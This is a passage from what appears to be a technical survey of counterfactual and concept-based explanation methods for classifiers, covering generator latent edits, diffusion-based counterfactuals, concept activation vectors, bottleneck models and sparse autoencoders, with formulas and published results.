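2. Average the changes over the images, and drop any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
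3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
4. Set aside the images in which this one change raised the score by more than a threshold, and repeat with the remaining images.

The procedure stops when it has enough coordinates or no images are left. Step 4 makes it less likely to choose several coordinates that account for the same images. The ranking takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 coordinates and 100 images would require 200,000 edited images in the first round alone.

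StylEx can explain a single photograph by listing the coordinates with the largest individual effects on its classification. It can also run a greedy search, much like SEDC's, that adds the next most influential change at each step until the class flips. For one leaf, three changes that each had a small effect flipped the classification when combined.

The coordinates come without names, so people have to watch what changes and describe it. Lang and colleagues tested how well this works in two ways. In one test, participants watched two animations of the same coordinate, then chose which of two other animations also showed it. For StylEx coordinates, they were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time across four classifiers, where guessing would give 50. For coordinates that an earlier method had chosen from an ordinary StyleGAN2, the range was 65 to 91 per cent. In the other test, participants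 described each change in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of a classifier that judges how old a person looks. All the descriptions of a coordinate had a word in common for every StylEx coordinate except one, but for fewer than half of the earlier method's coordinates.

The naming test covered only faces, cats and dogs, because laypeople know them well. Testing retinal scans would require specialists, who might agree less. Agreement on a name also shows only which change people notice most. A coordinate that everyone calls "glasses" could also change the skin slightly, and the classifier might be responding to that change.

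### Restricting the edit to a region or an object

A photograph taken from a car contains many things that could affect a driving classifier's decision. Suppose a counterfactual turns a traffic light green and also switches off the brake lights of the car ahead, and the classifier's output changes from "stop" to "move forward". A user cannot tell whether both changes were necessary.

STEEX lets the user choose which parts of an image the search may change. A segmentation network labels every pixel with one of 20 categories, such as road, car or tree. The encoder gives each category its own latent vector, and the generator fills in the original layout from these vectors. If the user selects "traffic light", the search may change only that vector. Jacob and colleagues found two faults in a driving model this way. Changing only the traffic light could switch the model's decision to "move forward"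 even though a stopped car was blocking the way. Changing only the buildings, by adding green or red gleams to their façades, could also switch the decision.

STEEX cannot move anything, because the layout is fixed, and it tends to restyle every car in the scene because all cars share one vector. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, deal with both limits by using a generator that composes a scene from 40 ellipses, or blobs. Each blob $k$ has five numbers $\phi_k$ for its position and shape (two coordinates, a scale, an aspect ratio and an angle) and a vector $\psi_k$ for its appearance. The distance in the search is

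$$d(z,z')=\sum_{k=1}^{40}\big(\lVert\phi_k-\phi'_k\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi'_k\rVert_1\big)$$

which adds up absolute differences and so favours edits to a few blobs. The user can restrict the search to positions, to appearance, or to particular blobs. In one scene, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, yet the classifier did not output "stop". An edit to that car alone showed that the output would have been "stop" with the car closer and its brake lights brighter.

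The generator learns its blobs without labels, so someone has to work out what each blob represents. Zemni and colleagues delete a blob and count how many pixels a segmentation network no longer labels as "car". These counts and the blobs' usual positions indicate that blob 30 is probably a car in the middle of the picture and blob 35 a car on the right.

The OCTET study also tested whether its explanations help people. It used a classifier trained to judge whether a car can turn right, with a deliberate flaw that let cars on the left affect its answer. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half of them also saw OCTET's counterfactuals. All forty then predicted the classifier's output on 12 new images. The group with counterfactuals was right 70 per cent of the time and the other group 52.5 per cent. When asked what they had noticed,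 65 per cent of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did. This is unusually direct evidence that latent edits can reveal a flaw, although about a third of the people who saw the edits still missed it. Because the second group saw no explanations, the study does not show whether OCTET helps more than other kinds of explanation, such as a heat map of important pixels.

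Restricting the search to a chosen region may exclude the nearest counterfactual. *SAFE* (2023) makes this objection to STEEX and instead limits edits to the pixels that a saliency map marks as influential for the classifier. That suits a user who doesn't suspect any particular feature, but someone who wants to know about the traffic light needs to choose the region herself.

### Editing a noisy copy with a diffusion model

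A diffusion model is trained on images with random noise added in many small steps, and it learns to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into a new image, or a half-noised photograph into a variation of that photograph.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, use the second ability in a method called DiME. They add noise to the photograph $x$ up to step 60 of 200, which blurs fine detail but keeps the overall structure:

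$$n_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $n_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises. DiME then removes the noise step by step and at each step pushes the image towards the target class. The classifier can't guide this directly, because it has only ever seen clean images. DiME therefore completes the denoising from the current step to get a clean image $\hat{x}_t$, runs the classifier on that, and carries the gradient back to the noisy image:

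$$\nabla_{n_t}L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_t}\Big[\lambda_c\,L_{class}\big(f(\hat{x}_t),y'\big)+\lambda_p\,L_{perc}(\hat{x}_t,x)\Big]$$

$L_{class}$ moves the image towards the target class, and $L_{perc}$ keeps it similar to the original. If the class has not changed by the end, DiME restarts with a larger $\lambda_c$.

The results look much more like photographs than earlier ones. A common measure of realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of the edited images with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. For a smile classifier on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 face photographs, DiME scored 3.17, while DiVE, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 29.4.

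DiME gives up named features, because its latent variables are noisy images in which no single number stands for "smile" or "glasses". The user has to compare the original and edited images to work out what changed, so the interpretable representation is whatever differences she notices. This makes it especially important that the edit leave irrelevant parts of the image unchanged.

A later method, ACE, addresses this. According to Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*), ACE sends the classifier's gradient through the diffusion model's noising and denoising, which filters out the directions that would give an adversarial example. It also penalises pixel changes, and after the search a procedure called RePaint restores the original pixels where it can. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to build masks that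 confine the edit to the relevant area.

### Testing more than realism and small changes

Bender and colleagues argue that these methods focus too much on producing realistic images with small changes. They value a blurry picture that reveals what the classifier uses more than a perfect picture that does not. They take three criteria from Swartout and Moore's 1993 paper on expert systems and give each a measure.

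**Fidelity** requires a plausible edit to which the classifier responds strongly. A generator alone cannot ensure this, because a classifier can have small quirks even among realistic images, and the search may exploit one of them. To test for this, Bender and colleagues train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and count how many of the counterfactuals change its answer too. **Understandability** requires few features to change. If $\Delta$ lists the changes in a set of meaningful attributes, such as the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, the score is

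$$1-\frac{\text{average of the other }|\Delta_i|}{\text{largest }|\Delta_i|}$$

which equals 1 when only one attribute changes. **Sufficiency** requires enough different counterfactuals to act on. For two counterfactuals of the same image, the score is $1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$, so it is zero if both change the same attributes in the same proportions.

Their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), has a component for each criterion. It trains an imitation of the classifier with smoother gradients and searches on that, which helps it avoid the classifier's small quirks. It uses a diffusion model to keep the images realistic, and it runs RePaint after every step, whereas ACE does so only at the end. When it searches for a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes it made in the first. If the first removed a bow tie, the second must keep the bow tie and might remove a hat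 instead. The search stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster relative of DiME. In some of their tests, the classifier had learned a known shortcut. In one set of CelebA faces, a copyright tag in the corner was correlated with smiling. In a set of tissue images, all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. To measure practical value, they gave the counterfactuals to a simulated user who knows the truth, retrained the classifier on that user's corrections, and recorded the share of its errors that disappeared on test data without the shortcut.

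| Images | Method | Class flipped (%) | Of these, imitation also flipped (%) | Diversity (out of 100) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 30.9 | 69.6 |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 8.3 | −3.8 |
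| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 22.0 |

On the faces, DiME flips the class in 88.5 per cent of cases, but only about one in eight of those edits also works on the imitation. Most of its valid counterfactuals therefore seem to depend on quirks of the original classifier's weights. On tissue, SCE gives 53 counterfactuals per 100 attempts that also work on the imitation, and FastDiME gives about 46. SCE's 100 per cent success rate on the imitation overstates this lead, because it counts only edits that had already flipped the original classifier.

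The test may also favour SCE, since SCE searches on one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. This objection is weaker for the share of errors removed, where SCE leads in all four set-ups with a shortcut, although no human took part.

A simpler test used artificial pictures of a square on a plain background and a classifier that had wrongly learned to rely on the background. SCE flipped every image and removed 93.4 per cent of the errors, while the other three methods flipped between 3 and 32 per cent. Without the smoothed imitation, SCE flipped only 2 per cent. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5 per cent, and fewer than half of those flips carried over to the imitation used for testing.

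### When one edit changes several properties

Changing one latent variable often changes more than one visible property, a problem known as entanglement. If a decoder also ages the face when it adds glasses, as in the earlier example, it may have learned from photographs in which most people with glasses are older.

Researchers usually measure this by running another network, called an oracle, on both pictures and counting how many of its 40 CelebA attribute predictions change. Jacob and colleagues report an average of 5.3 changed attributes for STEEX when the target was a smile, compared with 7.4 and 7.7 for two earlier methods. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that this count can be wrong because the oracle was trained on the same kind of photographs. It may itself associate wrinkles with glasses, so its predictions may change when nobody can see a difference in that attribute. They propose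 a different metric, Correlation Difference, to assess how well a method reveals such subtle correlations.

Most remedies limit what an edit can change. OCTET separates each object's position from its appearance, and separates objects from one another. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) allows changes only within a predefined region, which it fills in under the classifier's guidance. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) represents an image as a set of slots, one for each object or part, and edits the slots with a diffusion model. It reports that its changes are more localized than those of earlier methods, and that people in a user study preferred its edits.

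All of these limit where a change occurs, but several properties can depend on the same region of the image. An edit confined to the mouth could alter the smile, the lipstick and the apparent age together.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change in the image is due to the generator or the classifier. Bender and colleagues found that a classifier for blond hair changed its prediction when the hair became darker or when the face became more masculine, for example with a beard. If one edit had made both changes, a user could not have known whether the classifier used the beard or the generator had merely added it along with dark hair. SCE's locks help by producing separate edits, provided the generator can make one change without the other.

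### When the image changes before any edit

Encoding and decoding a photograph rarely reproduces it exactly, even without an edit. If reconstruction alone changes the classifier's answer, a reader of the counterfactual will wrongly attribute that change to the named edit. Comparing $f(x)$, the classifier's output for the original photograph, with $f(h(g(x),x))$, its output for the unedited reconstruction, reveals any such change.

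When Zemni and colleagues ran this check on OCTET, the encoder alone preserved the classifier's decision for 71.5 per cent of images. OCTET therefore refines each photograph's latent variables before editing, which raises the figure to 91.3 per cent and takes about 85 per cent of the 28 seconds spent on each image. The refinement includes a term that keeps the classifier's internal activations close to those for the original. Without that term, refinement preserved only 73.0 per cent of decisions, even though the reconstructions scored almost the same on standard measures of realism and visual similarity.

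Other generators lose more of the original image. STEEX sometimes drops lane markings and brake lights, which a driving classifier needs. When Jacob and colleagues reconstructed high-quality portraits with DiVE's generator, a face-recognition network matched only 45.9 per cent of the results to the original person.

Even with the extra term, almost 9 per cent of OCTET's reconstructions get a different decision than the original images before any edit. A program can detect and discard these, but the method then explains fewer images. Even when the decision stays the same, the reasons for it may change, since a reconstruction could lose one cue and exaggerate another. RePaint avoids the problem outside the edited area by copying the original pixels back, but the generator still has to redraw everything inside that area.

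### When the generator cannot show a cue

If the classifier depends on something that the generator never learned to produce, changing the latent variables cannot reveal it. Lang and colleagues demonstrated this by running AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2 and on one trained with the classifier. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose class flipped when at most ten coordinates were changed.

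| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Eye disease in retinal scans | 0.0% | 100% |

The two generators do about equally well on faces, where the relevant features are large and common. On retinal scans, the signs of disease are small, and the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes, so it could not flip the classification of a single image. The figures for cats and dogs are low because the two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes are too few. With 40 changes, the figure rises to 94 per cent.

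Training the generator with the classifier is an effective remedy but a slow one, because each new classifier needs a new generator. OCTET's generator, which does not depend on the classifier, took 17 days to train on one graphics processor. The remedy also preserves only what affects the classifier's output on the training images, so the generator could still fail to reproduce a cue that is rare in them.

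An omission is also hard to notice when the classifier uses several cues and the generator can produce one of them. STEEX cannot move objects, so it can never show that distance matters. Yet it flipped the decision on more than 99.5 per cent of images for every classifier that Jacob and colleagues tested, including one that decides whether a car can move forward. Zemni and colleagues used OCTET on the same driving classifier and found that the distance to the car in front affected its decisions. STEEX's users would have seen a valid counterfactual for almost every image, with no sign that a cue was missing. Planting a known cue, as Bender and colleagues did with the copyright tag, shows whether a method can find that cue, but gives little assurance about cues that nobody has thought to plant.

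## Named concepts and sparse autoencoder features

People can name a generator's latent variables only after seeing what they change. Other methods start with a named property, such as "striped", "bone spur" or "poor service", and look for something inside a network that corresponds to it. Researchers call this property a concept and treat it as a single feature of the explanation.

### A concept as a direction inside a network

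A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept through examples. To study "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (some of the paper's experiments used only 30, from a search engine) and a set of random photographs. She runs the network on both sets and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, which means finding a flat boundary with the striped examples mostly on one side. The concept activation vector is the vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

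Write $b$ for the part of the network below the chosen layer and $t$ for the part above it, so that $f(x)=t(b(x))$. The encoding of concept $i$ is the position of the activations relative to the boundary,

$$z_i = v_i\cdot b(x)+\phi_i$$

where $v_i$ is the concept vector with length 1 and $\phi_i$ sets where the boundary lies. A positive $z_i$ means that the photograph is on the "striped" side. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", Kim and colleagues measure how the zebra score $t_k$ responds to a tiny step along the vector:

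$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{t_k(b(x)+\epsilon v_i)-t_k(b(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla t_k(b(x))\cdot v_i$$

The concept's score for the zebra class is the share of zebra photographs with a positive $S_k$. Training produces a vector from any two sets of photographs, even sets of unrelated photographs, so Kim and colleagues repeat it, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They accept the concept only if its score consistently differs from one half.

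### Searching for the concepts that correct a mistake

The sensitivity $S_k$ describes a tiny step, and a counterfactual also needs to establish how far to go. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, turn the vectors into a search. They start from an input that the network has misclassified, such as a zebra labelled as an African hunting dog, and look for a few concepts whose addition or removal would produce the correct label $y$:

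$$\min_{w}\; L\Big(t\big(b(x)+\textstyle\sum_i w_i\tilde v_i\big),\,y\Big)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1+\beta\lVert w\rVert_2 \quad\text{with}\quad w_i^{\min}\le w_i\le w_i^{\max}$$

The term $L$ is large when the top of the network gives a label other than $y$. The weight $w_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ to add, and the $\alpha$ term pushes most of these weights to zero. Abid and colleagues scale each vector $\tilde v_i$ so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept found in the data used to learn that concept. For the zebra, a large positive weight on "stripes" would mean that more visible stripes would have helped.

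The limits on $w_i$ keep the edits realistic. For example, if the classifier for the concept "water" already detects it in a photograph, the search cannot add water. Without this rule, the method attributed one dog's misclassification to a lack of water, even though the dog was standing next to water. Abid and colleagues call this requirement "validity" and the change of label "correctness", which differs from the usual terminology in counterfactual research.

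For natural images, they built a bank of 170 concepts covering objects, settings, textures and image qualities, most of them with 100 positive and 100 negative examples. They kept the 168 whose classifiers were right at least 70 per cent of the time on new examples. They then trained 20 networks to tell five kinds of animal apart, each with a planted shortcut. In one, every dog in the training data appeared in snow, so the network failed on dogs without snow. For 50 such failures per network, they checked whether the planted concept was among the three with the highest scores:

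| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Full search over all concepts | 95% |
| Each concept tried alone | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Full search on a network without the shortcut | 4% |
| Three random concepts | 2% |

The low figure for the network without the shortcut means that the search does not select snow merely because the picture lacks it. Trying each concept alone does almost as well as the full search, so most of the success seems to come from having the right concept in the bank.

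On medical images, the results point to gaps in the training data. A skin-disease classifier was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified test cases with dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the largest negative weights. Another network, trained on frontal chest X-rays, failed on 150 images taken from the side, and "lateral view" had the largest negative weight for every one. Developers can use these explanations to decide which images to collect, although patients cannot act on them.

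### Making the prediction pass through the concepts

Concept vectors describe a network that learned without them. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts the concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make one layer exactly as wide as the list of concepts and train each of its units to match one of them. If $g$ predicts the concepts and $t$ computes the answer, the joint version of the training minimises

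$$\sum_n\Big[L_Y\big(t(g(x_n)),y_n\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_n),c_{nj}\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_n$ is the correct answer for example $n$, and $c_{nj}$ is the value that a person recorded for concept $j$. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to predicting the concepts accurately, relative to the answer. Two other versions train $g$ on the concepts first, and then train $t$ on either the predicted concepts or the recorded values.

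Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. For the knees, the jointly trained bottleneck model had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. For the birds, it misclassified 19.9 per cent, more than the ordinary network's 17.5 per cent.

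A user can change one predicted concept and recompute the model's answer, which gives statements such as "if the model had not predicted a narrow joint space, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". Changing concepts can also correct mistakes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded, the model's error on knee X-rays fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

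The main drawback is labelling, because every training example needs a value for every concept. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several later methods that use language models to generate and refine the concepts. These methods save labour, but they make it more important to check whether each concept's name fits what the network has learned.

### Editing an activation or editing the input

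Conceptual counterfactuals and bottleneck models both change numbers inside the network and leave the image alone. Koh and colleagues are explicit that they intervene on the predicted concept, "not on that concept in reality". The two kinds of edit compute different things:

$$\text{activation edit: } t\big(b(x)+\delta\big)\qquad\qquad \text{input edit: } t\big(b(x')\big)$$

Adding $\delta$ to the activations shows what the upper part of the network does when it receives a different value from the lower part. Changing the input to $x'$ shows what the whole model does with a different case. The two results agree only if the new input changes the activations by exactly $\delta$.

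Suppose a radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero in a bottleneck model and the predicted severity drops. The drop shows that the upper part of the model uses that value to predict severity. The prediction for an X-ray of the same knee without the spur could still be different, because the lower part would process the new image and might also output a wider joint space. If the lower part doesn't detect faint spurs, removing one from the X-ray won't change the prediction, even though editing the activation would.

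An activation edit also needs the right direction, and the vector that best detects a concept is often the wrong one to add. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain this with a model in which the activations are a sum of the concept and unrelated content:

$$a=\alpha s+\beta d$$

The network writes the concept along $s$ and the unrelated content along $d$, in amounts $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A good detector $w$ recovers $\alpha$ and ignores $\beta$, so it needs $w\cdot s=1$ and $w\cdot d=0$. Take a layer with two numbers, where snow lies along $s=(1,0)$ and brightness along $d=(1,1)$. The detector is then $w=(1,-1)$. Adding $w$ to the activations gives

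$$(1,-1)=2s-d$$

which is two units more snow and one unit less brightness. If the answer changes, either could be the cause. Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate the writing direction separately, from how the activations vary with the detector's reading, $\hat s=\mathrm{cov}[a,z]/\mathrm{var}[z]$, and use that for edits. Concept activation vectors are detectors, so this problem affects the search by Abid and colleagues as well. Their test with planted shortcuts suggests that the vectors are still good enough to pick out a strong cause, though it says less about the size of each weight.

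Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a language model that refuses some requests to explain what each kind of evidence supports. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, those activations affect refusal for the prompts tested. The experiment does not show that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

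### Turning a concept vector into a new image

A concept vector can also be used to edit an input if it lies in a space with a decoder. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, fit concept vectors in the latent space of an autoencoder, which compresses chest X-rays and rebuilds them. They fit each vector using 250 X-rays with a condition and 250 without it. Adding the vector for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) to an X-ray's latent representation and decoding the result enlarges the heart in the image, and subtracting the vector shrinks it.

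They first checked whether the vectors are stable. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, vectors from different samples of one hospital data set had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27, and those from a second data set only 0.22. Vectors with the same direction score 1, and random vectors score about 0. Averaging several vectors raised the similarity to 0.97 within the same data set and 0.41 between the two data sets. Although 0.41 is far above chance, the vector for atelectasis still points in a noticeably different direction depending on who collected and labelled the images.

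They then compared the changed pixels with boxes marking the condition, using the Jaccard coefficient (1 is a perfect match):

| Condition | Averaged concept vector (NIH data) | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Atelectasis | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

Latent Shift, an earlier method, edits the same kind of autoencoder by following a classifier's gradient. The concept vectors outperformed it only for the heart, which is large and always in roughly the same place. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder reproduces small features too poorly, and that a single direction cannot represent a nodule that may appear anywhere in the lung. Both tests concern the vectors and the location of the changes, and neither establishes that the edits would change a diagnostic model's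 output. The edited X-rays still need that check before they count as valid counterfactuals.

### Learning the features first and naming them afterwards

All these methods need someone to think of the concept. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from unlabelled data, and people name the features later. It turns a list of activations $a$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds $a$ from it:

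$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d z+b_d,\qquad \min\;\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The $\lambda$ term penalises the total size of $z$, so only a few features are active for any one input. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will stand for something specific. They name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

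Most work of this kind has studied the activations of language models. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) instead applies a sparse autoencoder to the input, a time series such as a heart trace or a record of energy demand. It changes some features, decodes the result into a new series and runs the model being explained on it. Because this is an input edit, it works even for a forecasting model available only through an online service.

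An ordinary sparse autoencoder might drop information the forecaster relies on, much as a generator trained without the classifier can leave out signs of eye disease. TimeSAE therefore adds three terms to the training loss. The first penalises differences between the forecaster's outputs for the original and rebuilt series, which limits the round-trip error. The second mixes features from different series, decodes the mixture and penalises the encoder if it fails to recover the mixed features. The third trains the autoencoder so that repeated edits to the same feature have similar effects on the forecaster. With all three terms, the faithfulness score on synthetic data was 2.12. It fell to 1.31 without the penalty on differing outputs, and the plain sparse autoencoder scored 1.21.

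The score is the squared change in the model's output when TimeSAE switches off the features it considers relevant, so higher is meant to be better. CounTS and StartGrad were the closest competitors on average rank:

| Data | TimeSAE | CounTS | StartGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Human activity sensors | 2.15 | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| Energy demand, first set | 2.12 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
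| Energy demand, second set | 2.09 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Long-jump movements | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.65 |

TimeSAE has the best score on three of the five data sets. However, an unnatural series can also cause a large change in output, as grey patches can in photographs. The score compares the edited series with the original rather than with its unedited reconstruction, so reconstruction errors can also raise it.

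### Changing tissue across a whole slide

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, and a scan of one slice can contain billions of pixels. Signs of disease may be spread across the whole scan, so a map of important regions may highlight nearly everything. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sparse autoencoder features to change how the tissue looks.

The researchers cut each slide into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, and an existing pathology network summarises each tile in 1,536 numbers. Their autoencoder expands these into 12,288 features, which it learned from 141 million tiles from 8,641 patients. A separate classifier weights the tiles and makes one prediction for the slide. An edit then takes four steps.

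1. Find the feature that is most strongly associated with the target class compared with the present class, counting highly weighted tiles more.
2. Average the full feature codes of the ten tiles that activate it most. This average, $p$, is the feature's prototype.
3. Move the code of each chosen tile towards the prototype, $z'=(1-s)z+s\,p$, usually with $s=0.9$. Decode $z'$ and mix the result with the tile's original 1,536 numbers.
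4. Give the mixture to a diffusion model, which paints a new tile to fit the tissue around it. Run the classifier again on the new image.

The fourth step makes this an input edit, because the new pixels go back through the whole pipeline. Qin and colleagues tried nine changes of class on 134 slides. The amount of tissue they had to change varied widely:

| Change of class | Share of tissue tiles edited | Probability of the target class |
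|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, growth pattern 4 to 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | about 6% | near 1.0 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | about 25% | near 1.0 |
| Breast or lung, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to negative | 50% | near 1.0 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes some of these cancers. A counterfactual that changes half the slide is not minimal, so for HPV the method is better at showing what the classifier associates with each class than at finding the smallest change that would alter its prediction.

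Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two judging each case. In 55 of the 60 judgements, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than both alternatives, and in 58 they found the edited image closer to the target class than the original. Both alternatives were variants of SCALE's own pipeline, so the plausibility ratings don't establish that it beats other published generators. The classifier reads tiles through the same network whose outputs guide the diffusion model, so an edit could have moved the classifier toward the target class through faint textures. The pathologists' judgements about the target class make this less likely for the cases they saw.

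One of the two alternatives changed only the selected feature out of 12,288, and it often damaged the image or changed unrelated tissue. Moving towards the prototype looks better because it changes many features at once, but the feature's name then describes the edit less exactly. If the named feature is "keratinisation", the edit also adds whatever else the ten prototype tiles have in common, and the classifier may be responding to that.

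### The same review with worse service

In text, people can make a concept edit directly. Deleting words can remove praise for a waiter, but a person can also rewrite the sentence so that the waiter is rude. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, introduced a collection of restaurant reviews edited in this way, in which each edit changes the food, the service, the noise or the ambiance. The effect of worse service on a model that predicts star ratings is then

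$$f(x_{\text{service}\to\text{negative}})-f(x)$$

If the model gives the original review 4.2 stars and the edited one 3.1, the edit lowers the rating by 1.1 stars. Averaging this difference over many reviews gives the concept's general effect, and researchers can check whether an explanation method produces the same figure.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) reports that annotators built the collection by editing 2,299 real reviews according to instructions such as changing the service from positive to unknown. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers labelled every text for each of the four concepts, and five gave it a star rating. The concept labels help check whether an edit changed only the intended concept. If crowdworkers who read a "worse service" version also judge the food to be worse, the change in the model's output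 has two possible causes.

*Causal Proxy Models* also uses a cheaper substitute, another real review with the same labels for food, noise and ambiance but bad service. Both texts are natural, but they may differ in length, cuisine and anything else the four labels don't cover. Language models can write edited versions in bulk without the cost of annotators, but they may make the whole review angrier even when the instruction mentions only the service. The labels don't record tone, so changes in tone need a separate check.

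All such edits are approximate, so exact effects are hard to obtain. Oublal and colleagues adopt a weaker requirement from 2023 work by Gat and colleagues, that a method should at least rank concept changes correctly by the size of their effects. If bad service lowers a model's rating more than noise does, the explanation should show this even if both estimates are slightly off. Oublal and colleagues prove that edits made through a sparse autoencoder preserve the order when the approximation errors are small enough compared with the difference between the effects, so two concepts with nearly equal effects can still be ranked in the wrong order.

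In 2025, Joshi and colleagues described sparse shift autoencoders, which learn to separate features using pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If its assumptions hold, the method recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot tell them apart, and an edit to the learned feature will change both.

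### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A search for counterfactuals can use only the concepts in its bank. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept from their bank, the method returned others that resemble it or tend to occur with it. Such a result might give a developer a useful hint, but it would be wrong as a counterfactual. For example, if the bank lacked "snow", the method might return "mountain", but adding mountains to the photograph would not necessarily correct the label.

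Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a measure of how much a list leaves out. They keep only the concept scores $z$ of each input, train a small network $m$ to rebuild the activations from them, and see how accurate the model still is:

$$\eta=\frac{\max_m \Pr\big[\,t(m(z))\text{ gives the right label}\,\big]-r}{\Pr\big[\,f(x)\text{ gives the right label}\,\big]-r}$$

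Here $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A completeness of 1 means that the concepts support the same accuracy as the full model, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, leaving out one concept lowers the score from 1 to 0. The model answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present independently with probability 1/2. If any one concept is unknown, the others predict the answer no better than guessing.

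For a single yes/no concept and a model with two answers, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the main term needs no extra network:

$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\big|\cdot\Pr(c(x)=\ell)$$

The model's answers and the concept's values are both coded as $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose half the photographs contain stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Its average answer is then 0.8 for photographs with stripes and −0.6 for those without. The term comes to 0.85, so someone told only whether there are stripes could predict the model's answer 85 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, which makes the completeness 0.7.

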